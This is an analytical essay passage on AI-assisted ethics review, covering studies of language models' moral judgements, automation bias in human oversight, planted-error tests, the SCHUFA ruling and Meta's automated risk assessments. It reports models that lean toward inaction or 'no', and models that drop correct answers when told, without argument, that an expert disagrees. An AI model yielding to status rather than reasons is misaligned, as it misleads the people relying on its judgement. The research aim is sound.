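A sound judgement should not depend on the question's wording. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that language models' judgements sometimes do. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 on moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and most also tended to answer "no". A model that tends to answer "no" might do so both when a board asks whether to approve the hiring tool and when the board asks whether to reject it.

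A later study of medical dilemmas found less trouble with wording. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) rephrased the cases for three models without changing their ethical content, and on average fewer than 9% of the decisions changed. Asking the original question again changed about 3%, and reversing the values at stake in a case changed 23%. The two studies do not conflict, but a board should try both tests, because rewording a case is different from turning the question round.

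Chandak and colleagues mainly wanted to compare the priorities of 12 models with those of 25 American physicians. They wrote 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options. In one case, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Holding the patient promotes beneficence (the patient's good) and nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), but violates autonomy and justice.

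The researchers score an option +1 for each value it promotes and −1 for each it violates. They then look for the weights, *w*, that best explain someone's choices across all the cases. If the alternative to holding the patient were neutral on all four values, the formula would be:

log-odds of holding the patient = *w*(beneficence) + *w*(nonmaleficence) − *w*(autonomy) − *w*(justice)

Log-odds express a probability, and a higher figure means the choice is more likely. Somebody who keeps refusing to override patients' wishes will get a high weight for autonomy.

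Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the normal range for the physicians. This range covered the 95% of individual physicians closest to the group's combined profile. The exceptions were GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Autonomy made up between 6.1% and 12.8% of the weighting for these four models, compared with 43.7% of the physicians' combined weighting.

Those percentages depend partly on who labelled the options. When other physicians relabelled which values each option promoted, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, although the ranking of models by their distance from the physicians changed much less. The physicians were also volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, so a model that differs from them is not necessarily wrong. Still, a patient who cares a great deal about making their own decisions would want to know which kind of model was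 advising them.

A model's repeated answers to the same case also varied far less than the answers of different physicians. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and its answers were no more likely to vary on the cases that divided the physicians. A board therefore can't find out whether a question is controversial by asking one model ten times.

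The models' explanations were more balanced than their decisions. On average, the models mentioned 86% of the relevant values on both sides before choosing. A board might reasonably use such an explanation as a list of considerations and ignore the decision.

Consistency does not show that a model is right either. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, asked five models 60 yes-or-no questions about medical ethics three times each. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, never changed its answer. But it endorsed the proposed action only 16.7% of the time, compared with between 38.9% and 44.4% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It may have been consistently too reluctant. Mitsuyama and colleagues had no reference answers, and they state that their results do not establish ethical correctness.

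### Testing a judge without an answer key

Human boards also lack an answer key, so a fair test should give models and boards the same exercise. It could begin with the parts of a review that have known answers. Testers might hide three known problems in a real application for a hiring tool and count how many each reviewer finds. They should also count false alarms, since a reviewer who objects to everything will find all three.

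For the value judgements, the testers could send the application to several boards as well as the model. If five of eight boards approve the tool and three refuse it, either verdict from the model is within the range of human opinion. If all eight refuse and the model approves, the testers should find out why. The model may have missed something, or the boards may have misread a rule that the model applied correctly. Because boards often disagree, comparing the model with a single board would be much less informative. The application should be new, so that the boards' decisions cannot be in the model's training data.

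The testers could then change one detail at a time. The verdict should stay the same if they change the vendor's name or reverse the question, but a reviewer should at least reconsider if the vendor removes the applicants' right to appeal. They could also remove the names from all the reports and ask recruiters, lawyers and rejected applicants to look for factual mistakes and missing arguments. This is more useful than asking which report they like, because readers can point to a mistake.

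A good judge should also respond to reasons rather than status. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) tested this with 1,989 questions from medicine, science and law that had correct answers. After a model answered, they told it, without giving any argument, that another assistant specialising in the field disagreed. Accuracy fell for all five models in the main test, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

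This can happen even when a model is more willing to change its wrong answers than its right ones. If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, changing answers improves accuracy only when:

(share of wrong answers changed ÷ share of right answers changed) > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

Suppose a model judges 100 tools and gets 90 right. After an objection, it changes four of its 10 wrong answers and nine of its 90 right ones. Its score falls from 90 to 85, even though it was four times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. At 90% accuracy, it would need to be more than nine times as likely for its score to rise. Tang and Lin also tried four newer models on a smaller set of questions, and only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to avoid losing accuracy.

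This calculation is impossible for a disputed ethical question because nobody knows which of the first answers were right. If a model drops its objection to the hiring tool after the vendor's expert complains, the board can't tell from the reversal alone whether the model corrected a mistake or gave in. The board has to judge whether the expert offered a good reason.

Reviewers could also predict what will happen if the company uses the tool, such as how many disabled applicants it will wrongly reject, and the testers could compare those predictions with the results a year later. All these tests can expose a bad judge, whether human or machine, but they would not settle how much weight equality deserves against speed. Passing every test would be a reason to trust a model's facts and reasoning, but would not give it the authority to choose a company's values.

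### An artificial moral adviser

One proposal avoids that difficulty by letting the user supply the values. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu imagine a program that asks users about their moral principles, gathers the relevant facts, and advises them on what those principles imply. Savulescu also worked on the Chat-IRB proposal.

The idea draws on the "ideal observer" in moral philosophy, an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and is impartial, calm and consistent. People fall short because they are tired, biased or badly informed. The adviser would have some of the ideal observer's qualities, but would apply the user's principles rather than its own. If an ethics board told it that equal treatment mattered more than speed, it could search the evidence on the hiring tool and recommend the setting that best fitted that priority.

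The main objection is that the user's values may be wrong. If a company regards an unbroken career as a sign of merit, the adviser would help it penalise parents who took time off work. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, 2020) argues that such an adviser would leave people too passive and do little to improve their values. It favours a program that questions people's reasons and leaves them to reach their own conclusions.

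Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser could still reveal contradictions. It might show that the board is about to accept a tool with a larger gap between men and women than the gap that led it to reject another tool last year. The members would then have to find a relevant difference between the tools or change their minds about one of them. But if they were consistently unfair, there would be no contradiction for the adviser to reveal.

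Board members may also disagree on principles. Somebody would have to decide whose values to give the model, or how to combine them, and that is already a large part of the board's job.

Current models do not fit the proposal very well because they already favour some values over others. Chandak and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a model can adopt different values on request, and that the evidence so far suggests it can do so only to a limited extent. A board that told a model to put autonomy first would need to check that it did, using cases like the psychiatric one.

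### When everyone asks the same few models

Suppose 20 companies are considering the same harmful hiring tool, and each company's ethics board has a 10% chance of missing the harm. If the boards work independently, two companies on average will buy the tool, and the chance that all 20 will buy it is practically zero. If all 20 boards follow a single model with the same 10% chance of missing the harm, the average is still two, but there is a 90% chance that no company buys the tool and a 10% chance that all 20 do.

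Sharing a model therefore does not have to increase the number of mistakes, but it concentrates them on the same applicants. Someone whom the tool wrongly rejects at two companies can apply to the other 18, but someone whom it rejects at all 20 may have to leave the industry. Chandak and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where patients can ask another doctor for a second opinion but may be assessed by the same model each time.

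Accepting this risk could be reasonable if the model is good enough. A model that missed the harm only 2% of the time would reduce the average number of purchases from two to 0.4, and its developer could correct a mistake for all 20 companies at once. The companies would have to decide whether fewer mistakes are worth a small chance of a much larger one.

Using several models would help if they made different mistakes. Five models that were each right 70% of the time would, like the five board members earlier, reach the right majority verdict about 84% of the time if they erred independently. But suppose the models' shared training makes them all right or all wrong in 60% of cases, and they err independently in the rest. Their majority would then be right about 75% of the time (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 84%), which is not much better than one model alone.

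Models seem to share many mistakes on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

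The evidence on value judgements is mixed. In the study of conference abstracts, the three models scored 0.76 for agreement with one another about impact, higher than any of them scored with the human reviewers. The gap is large, but its exact size means little because Liu and colleagues used different formulas for the two comparisons. Chandak and colleagues, however, found that priorities did not vary significantly more or less among their 12 models than among the physicians. Mitsuyama and colleagues found that pairs of models gave the same verdict 79% of the time, which leaves a fair amount of disagreement.

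A company could use that variety by asking a panel of models with different priorities. Chandak and colleagues warn that choosing the panel is itself a value judgement. If four of its five models gave little weight to autonomy, a four-to-one vote would reflect the choice of models more than the merits of the case.

Disagreement also helps boards notice problems. If some of the 20 boards refuse the hiring tool, the others have a reason to look at it again. If all 20 approve it on the advice of the same model, the first warning may have to come from rejected applicants, most of whom will not know that the tool exists.

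## Does a board still judge for itself after seeing a machine's answer?

If 20 boards consult the same model, the effect depends on how closely each board follows it. A board could check the model's report on the hiring tool against the vendor's documents and disagree whenever it found a good reason. But the members may also accept the report's conclusion before they start talking, even if they all sincerely believe they are making up their own minds.

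### Anchoring and automation bias

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

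A risk score at least has something to do with the question, so some movement towards it may be sensible. If each board member writes down a rating before seeing the score, the board can work out how far the score moved them:

weight on the score = (final rating − first rating) ÷ (score − first rating)

A weight of 0 means that the member ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. A member who first rated the hiring tool's risk at 70, then saw a score of 40 and settled on 46, gave the score a weight of (46 − 70) ÷ (40 − 70), or 0.8. That could be reasonable if the score led them to notice a safeguard they had overlooked. If they can't name anything they learned, they probably changed their rating because of the number itself.

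Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, the board might never ask about career breaks because the program didn't mention them. In an error of commission, people follow the machine against the evidence. The board might accept the program's report that the hiring tool treats men and women alike, although the vendor's own results show an eight-point gap.

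Expertise does not reliably stop people from being swayed by a machine's wrong answer. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

The evidence on anchoring is more mixed. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) found that people predicting whether defendants would be arrested again did not anchor on a risk tool's predictions. But participants dealt with most cases in under ten seconds, so a board that spends an hour on a file may behave quite differently.

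A score can also change what people think about. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk assessment. An EPS board receives a privacy score but has no environmental questionnaire, so it might spend most of its meeting on privacy, even if every member thought the score was wrong.

### Moral choices after a fake AI assessment

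Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether a supposed AI assessment could influence people's moral decisions. American participants repeatedly chose whether to give a donor kidney to a patient who would live longer with it or to one who had more children to support. Before choosing, some participants read that an AI model had found they cared more about life expectancy than about dependants, or the reverse. The researchers had no such model and assigned these statements at random.

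In an experiment with 322 people, those who received no assessment chose the patient expected to live longer 45% of the time. Those told in their assessment that they favoured life expectancy did so 56% of the time, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Telling people that they favoured dependants had no clear effect.

A further experiment, with 369 people, produced a weaker result for AI. The life-expectancy assessment raised the figure from 40% to 45%, which could easily be chance. When the researchers attributed the same assessment to "expert psychologists", the figure rose to 60%, which was a highly significant difference. A board may therefore need to worry at least as much about deferring to a confident human expert as about deferring to AI. However, few people had used a chatbot in 2020, and people might react differently to an AI assessment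 now.

In a smaller experiment, 91 people made ten choices before they saw the fake assessment, and it had no detectable effect. Chan and colleagues suggest that these people had already formed their own rules for choosing. This is encouraging for a board that wants to judge first, but the patients in that experiment were also easier to compare, so choosing first may not fully explain the result.

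These participants faced an ethical question, but each decided alone, and the assessments described the participants' own values rather than recommending a patient. An ethics board's situation is rather different, because its members decide together and a "high risk" label rates the product they are reviewing.

### Do groups follow machines less?

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, found that groups followed a machine's predictions more than individuals did, even though one member of a group can notice what another has missed. For each of six defendants, participants saw the prediction of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used, and then predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. 93 participants worked alone, and the rest formed 92 groups of two or three, who had to reach agreement in an online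 chat.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the program overall | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Predicted correctly | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups were 13 percentage points more accurate than individuals when the COMPAS program was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. COMPAS was right about only 57% of the defendants in the experiment, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

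With a better program, the groups' deference would have paid off. If *a* is the share of cases the program gets right, following it as often as the groups did beats following it as often as the individuals did when:

13*a* > 15(1 − *a*), or *a* > 0.54

If the program were right 80% of the time and people behaved the same way, the groups would be right 67% of the time and individuals 60%, both worse than the program alone. Deferring to the program can therefore make sense, but how much to defer depends on how often the program is right, and an ethics board cannot look that up for a disputed moral question.

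The chat logs suggest why the groups deferred. Some began by discussing whether the program was right instead of discussing the defendant. Others used the program to break a tie, as when one participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." An ethics board that broke ties this way would let the program decide the cases that divide its members. A board with an odd number of voting members could avoid most ties by taking a vote.

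Groups did have some advantages. When they correctly rejected the program's prediction, they were more confident than individuals who did the same. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points.

These participants were strangers who earned a small bonus for each correct answer, and their question had a factual answer. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, observed teams making real decisions with an algorithm. It suggests that working in teams may have contributed to the tool's success, though it could not directly compare teams with individuals.

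Adding more AI advisers does not seem to solve the problem of deference either. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on tasks about income, reoffending and dating. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one on income and dating, but having more advisers did not consistently change how much they relied on the advice. People with three advisers also felt less autonomous than the others.

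None of these experiments tested a group deciding an ethical question. Chan's participants made moral choices alone, and Chiang's groups made predictions. An ethics board would plausibly defer to a machine too, but these figures are not a basis for estimating how much.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Many governments allow officials to use a risky program if a person oversees its decisions. Green examined 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws.

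Most of the evidence contradicts the policies' assumption that people can catch a program's mistakes. People often accept bad advice and also reject good advice. American judges, for example, have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A board that regularly overrules a program is therefore not necessarily judging well.

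Green also objects that ineffective oversight does harm of its own. It reassures people about a program they might otherwise reject, and it shifts the blame to whoever was supposed to check the result. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. Green thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible, because they had put an unreliable system into use.

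Green also finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, but upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the score. He argues that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a decision, and that if a score does change decisions, the judge's discretion does not remove the worry about its influence.

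An ethics board can partly answer Green's objection. A high risk score might lead members to read a table of test results they would have skipped, and those results might change their minds. The score has then affected the decision, but through evidence the members can examine and explain. If the score is the only reason they can give for changing their minds, the objection still applies.

His argument does not apply to every ethics board. It concerns people who review individual predictions, and he explicitly separates them from institutions that govern algorithms. He proposes that before a public agency uses a program, it should justify the program in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain public approval. A board that decides whether the company may buy the hiring tool is closer to this proposal than to the oversight he criticises. But if a program scores every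 tool and the board only checks the scores, its members are in the same position as the judges.

Defenders of oversight can reply that much of the evidence comes from badly designed arrangements. Green himself mentions an evaluation in which staff screening child welfare cases overrode many of a program's errors, and he accepts that better design could probably help. EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight, taken from work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the program's output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role.

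Each condition can fail separately. In 2020 England's exams regulator had an external advisory group for its grading algorithm, but the group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. Polish job centre advisers had the formal power to override a program that classified unemployed people, but some managers discouraged or forbade it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices, but their targets rewarded them for issuing more.

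The condition about intentions may be the hardest for a company's ethics board to meet. EDPS describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals made decisions about hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a program designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests above fairness. A board of managers could have plenty of time, information and authority and still approve the hiring tool because the company wants it.

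EDPS agrees with Green that human oversight cannot rescue a defective system and may make it look legitimate. They disagree mostly about what better design can achieve. Meeting the four conditions makes good oversight possible, but someone still has to check whether the board catches errors.

### When a score counts as the decision

European law has faced a similar question about credit scores. A woman in Germany was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit information agency, gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it gave her the score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose how it weighted the information. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

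The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), ruled that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

The judges were concerned about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank generally lacked the information to explain it. Credit scoring can still be lawful after the ruling, because the GDPR permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, with safeguards for the person concerned.

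The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information thinks the reasoning extends to programs that sort job applications. Its *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) adds that whoever makes the final decision needs the expertise and time to scrutinise the machine's suggestion. A recruiter who interviews only the people at the top of the hiring tool's list might not meet that standard.

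Human authority over decisions can still affect how a court rules. On 1 September 2025, an Austrian court ruled that a program estimating job seekers' prospects did not breach the GDPR. According to Eurofound (2025), the EU agency for living and working conditions, the court confirmed that advisers kept full authority over decisions. The news site PPC Land reports that advisers could override the program and that the ruling overturned a 2020 ban. Having this authority does not show how often advisers use it, whereas the SCHUFA ruling was based on what banks usually did.

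The SCHUFA ruling concerns decisions about individuals. It might cover the hiring tool's rankings, but it would not cover an ethics board's approval of the tool, because an impact score describes a product rather than a person. The ruling is still a useful comparison, because if a low impact score leads the board to approve a tool almost every time, the score may in practice determine the decision.

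### Agreement rates and planted errors

A company might try to test whether its board still judges for itself by counting how often the board agrees with the program. EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That might mean the tool was nearly always right and officers corrected the exceptions, or that it was often wrong and they rarely noticed.

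Planting errors can help show whether a board still judges for itself. In an invented example, an ethics board reviews 200 files, each with a program's risk score. Testers have put wrong scores in 20 files and confirmed that the other 180 are correct. The board overrides five scores, all of them planted. It has accepted 195 of the 200 scores (97.5%) but caught only five of the 20 errors (25%).

Other boards could have reviewed the same files quite differently:

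| Invented board | Planted errors overridden | Correct scores overridden | Agreement with the program | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board in the example | 5 | 0 | 97.5% | 25% |
| A board that overrides only correct scores | 0 | 5 | 97.5% | 0% |
| A board that overrides a quarter of scores at random | 5 | 45 | 75% | 25% |
| A perfect board | 20 | 0 | 90% | 100% |

The random board looks the most independent, but it catches no more errors than the board in the example, and it rejects 45 correct scores. Even the perfect board agrees with the program 90% of the time. A company that set its board a target for disagreement would risk encouraging random disagreement.

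The members in the example might feel quite vigilant, because every score they overrode was wrong. They would have no reason to suspect they had missed 15 errors unless the testers told them. Because the test included only 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the share the board would catch is wide, from about 9% to 49%.

The planted scores need to contradict something in the file. Testers could give a hiring tool the score of a harmless scheduling program, or change an answer so that it conflicts with the vendor's test results. If they planted a score that was merely debatable, they would be testing whether the board shared their values. Most of the errors should make tools look too safe, because those are the errors that could harm applicants. The testers must correct every planted score before the company acts on the board's decision.

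### Remedies for deference

The simplest remedy is for board members to judge a tool before they see its score. Green says asking people for a preliminary decision can improve how they work with algorithms, and EDPS recommends considering this step where time allows. An EPS board currently reads the scores and the survey before it rates the system. It could instead read the developer's answers, write down its ratings, and only then look at the scores.

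This takes longer, and members may become too attached to their first ratings and ignore a program that is right. It is also harder with a machine-drafted assessment, because the draft may be the board's main source of information. Members would have to read at least some of the vendor's original documents first, so the machine's draft would save less time.

Recording reasons before seeing the machine's score makes it easier to tell whether a later change of mind was justified. A member might write that the hiring tool is high-risk because it penalises career breaks. If they lower the rating after seeing the score, they should say what changed their view of that penalty. Members need to give their own reasons, since an explanation from the machine can worsen their judgement. EDPS describes an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressant treatments, in which wrong recommendations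 with simple explanations significantly reduced their accuracy.

Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval only when staff override a program. Green lists this among the practices that researchers should evaluate. It risks making agreement less work than disagreement, which matters especially late in a long meeting. A board could remove that incentive by requiring a short written reason for every decision, including those that follow the program.

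A board could also appoint a dissenter, who must argue against the program's answer. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that a second adviser is a common way to help people who might otherwise depend on one. It treats whether this carries over to AI advice as an open question, and set out to test second human opinions alongside AI advice. A member who always objects because it is their job may become easy to ignore. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that sincere dissent stimulated more original thinking than a devil's advocate did.

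More disagreement may not mean better decisions. In Chiang's experiment, groups whose members approached the cases differently relied less on the program but were no more accurate. Hiding the program's score from one or two members until they have given their verdict might work better. They would then disagree only when they had reached a different conclusion themselves. The EDPS suggests something similar in its parallel version of the "four-eyes principle", in which two people assess a case without knowing each other's decision.

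Planted errors can keep a board alert as well as test it. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons and other threats into X-ray scans, and screeners learn immediately whether they spotted them. An ethics board could be told that some of its files contain planted errors and learn which ones at the end of each meeting. This might make members check every file more carefully, but they would also do better on the test than if they didn't know about it.

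The same test can compare the remedies. The board could see the score first for half the files and judge first for the other half, with the same number of planted errors in each half. The testers should also count the correct scores that the board rejects, in case a remedy only makes members more suspicious. They would probably need far more than 20 errors to measure a modest improvement, so several companies might have to pool their results.

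If a board still misses most of the planted errors, the company should not cite the board's approval as a reason to trust the program. The company could give members fewer files and more time, or stop showing them the program's scores. Until one of those changes works, it would have to justify the scores as if nobody were checking them.

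## Which cases can be settled without the board?

If a company sends its ethics board fewer projects, the rest go ahead without the board. A company with enough projects can hardly avoid this. A board that can properly examine eight projects at a monthly meeting will get through 96 a year. If it met every working day, it would still manage only about 2,000. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, puts the number of risk and compliance reviews at Meta at tens of thousands a year.

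Meta could appoint more reviewers. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025), Keith Enright, a former chief privacy officer at Google, says that resources for privacy have not come close to keeping up with the growing volume and speed of business, and that people have long expected technology to close the gap. The shortage is partly a choice, since Meta could presumably afford more reviewers. Its revenue nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024, to $164.5 billion, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*.

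Even a very rich company would waste its reviewers' time if they deliberated over every new button. A person or a program has to do triage, sorting the cases that need the board from those that do not.

### What triage misses

In an invented example, a company has 1,000 projects in a year, of which 20 are seriously harmful. A triage program clears 900 projects and sends 100 to the ethics board. It catches 80% of the harmful ones:

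| | Sent to the board | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not seriously harmful | 84 | 896 | 980 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Triage helps the board use its time better, because 16% of the projects it reviews are harmful, compared with only 2% of all projects. If the board recognises 75% of the harmful projects it reviews when it can study each file carefully, it will stop 12 of the 20 harmful projects overall. If it had to review all 1,000 projects in the same number of hours, it would have a tenth of the time for each and would need to recognise more than 60% of the harmful ones to do better. Triage can therefore protect people better than a rushed review of everything.

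The drawback is that four harmful projects launch without any board member seeing them. Overall accuracy obscures this, as agreement rates do. The program sorted 91.2% of the projects correctly, but a program that cleared every project would sort about 98% correctly and catch none of the harmful ones.

The company could make the program more cautious. Suppose a lower threshold sends 300 projects to the board and catches 19 of the harmful ones. The board would have to do 200 more reviews to see three more harmful projects. Sending a project to the board is worthwhile when:

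*p* × *H* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the review prevents a serious harm, *H* is how bad that harm would be, and *c* is the burden of the review, including the delay. If the board would stop all three of the extra harmful projects, *p* is 3/200, so the lower threshold is worthwhile if a serious harm is more than about 67 times as bad as the burden of one review.

Past cases can help the company estimate *p*, but weighing *H* against *c* is an ethical decision, like choosing the weights in a scoring rule. This decision affects all 1,000 projects, so the board itself should at least choose the threshold.

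A company might hope to catch the four missed projects by auditing a random sample of the cleared ones. An audit of 5% would cover 45 projects. The chance that it includes at least one of the four is:

1 − (855/900 × 854/899 × 853/898 × 852/897) ≈ 19%

Even that figure assumes the auditors recognise the harm whenever they see it. If they recognise it 75% of the time, the figure falls to about 14%. To have a 90% chance of including at least one of the four, the company would have to audit about 44% of the cleared projects, which would defeat much of the purpose of triage.

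A clean audit is also weak evidence of safety. If the auditors found nothing wrong in 45 of the 900 projects, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with more than 50 harmful projects in total. Small audits are much better at detecting common faults. If a tenth of the teams had answered the triage questions wrongly, a sample of 45 would almost certainly include at least one of them.

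### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta has automated much of its triage. For years, its reviewers assessed whether each new feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content, and product teams could not release an update to billions of people until the reviewers approved it. According to EPIC, an American privacy group, a 2020 order by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, requires Meta to review the privacy and security risks of each new or modified product.

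In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would then check itself that it had met these requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team would decide whether to ask for a review.

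Product teams have a reason not to ask for human review, since Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. He thought automation could streamline the reviews but would lower their quality if Meta pushed it too far. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable to automation, saying that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI because people can do only so much. She added that people must also check the systems.

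Meta said that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But NPR had seen documents in which Meta considered automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and the spread of violent content and falsehoods.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said staff had looked at the decisions they were already making, written down in advance those that needed no nuanced discussion, and had software apply them. For instance, people could write rules for deleting data, and the software could check a new product against them before a final human review. Any issue that the software flagged or the rules did not cover would go to a person. Sherman confirmed that teams would fill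 in a questionnaire and get an instant decision, and he named youth protection among the first areas to use the process.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Sherman described who writes the rules, while NPR's sources worried about who reviews the product. People can write the rules without anyone judging a particular feature, as with any fixed scoring rule. "Low-risk" is similarly ambiguous. Deciding how long to keep a teenager's search history may be routine even though the area is sensitive, but someone had to judge that it was routine.

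The accounts differ more over how a case reaches a person. NPR reported that product teams decide whether to send it to one, while Sherman said that flagged and uncovered issues go to people. Both can be true, but the safeguard still depends on the product team, because the software can flag only what the team's answers reveal. If a team doesn't realise that children will use its feature, the software may have nothing to flag.

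NPR's report alarmed campaigners in Britain, where the Online Safety Act requires social media companies to assess the risks of their services. Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025) is a letter from charities and experts to the regulator, Ofcom. They urged Ofcom to declare that mainly automated assessments would not normally meet the legal standard of "suitable and sufficient". They also suggested that Meta should have to assess the risks of changing its assessment process. This seems sensible, because a fault in triage can affect every project that passes through it.

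The Guardian's *UK campaigners raise alarm over report of Meta plan to use AI* (2025) reports that Ofcom said it was considering the campaigners' concerns, and that companies should tell it who completed, reviewed and approved each assessment. Meta accused the campaigners of deliberately misstating its approach, and said its experts had built a tool that helps teams identify which legal and policy requirements apply to a product.

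Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, object that AI can only repeat patterns from past assessments, so a program trained on Meta's record would approve the kinds of harmful product that Meta approved before and would miss new dangers. Programs that learn from old approvals do carry this risk. The objection applies less to rules written by hand, though these can also miss dangers that nobody foresaw. The claim is also too strong for AI in general, since language models have found flaws that human reviewers overlooked.

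Some evidence also counts against human review. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved an internal policy that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Human review did not prevent that decision, and a program that applied the policy faithfully would have allowed the same conversations.

In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, quotes a memo to staff from Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product. Protti wrote that a more consistent and automated process had made compliance more accurate and reliable, so Meta needed fewer roles in some areas. Radical Compliance put the cuts at more than 100 people, apparently from teams that worked on Meta's settlement with the FTC. It also noted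 that the published parts of the memo mention automation but not AI, so the cuts may be due more to ordinary software than to language models.

Meta would not tell Bloomberg Government how many people it had laid off or how many still worked on privacy compliance. The second number matters more, because Meta defends the new process by saying that people handle the difficult cases and audit the rest, which requires enough staff to do both.

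By March 2026, Meta was describing the process more boldly, with Protti writing that AI was now at the core of risk review. It did a first pass in most cases, while experts checked its accuracy and focused on the most novel and important problems. Protti maintained that people still make the rules, but the goal was for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", which is close to what NPR had reported ten months earlier.

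Protti also says the new process has produced dramatically better outcomes, but he gives no figures. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether the automated triage catches 80% of harmful projects or 30% without the numbers the invented table above includes: how many projects people examine, how many harmful ones the software clears, and what the audits have found.

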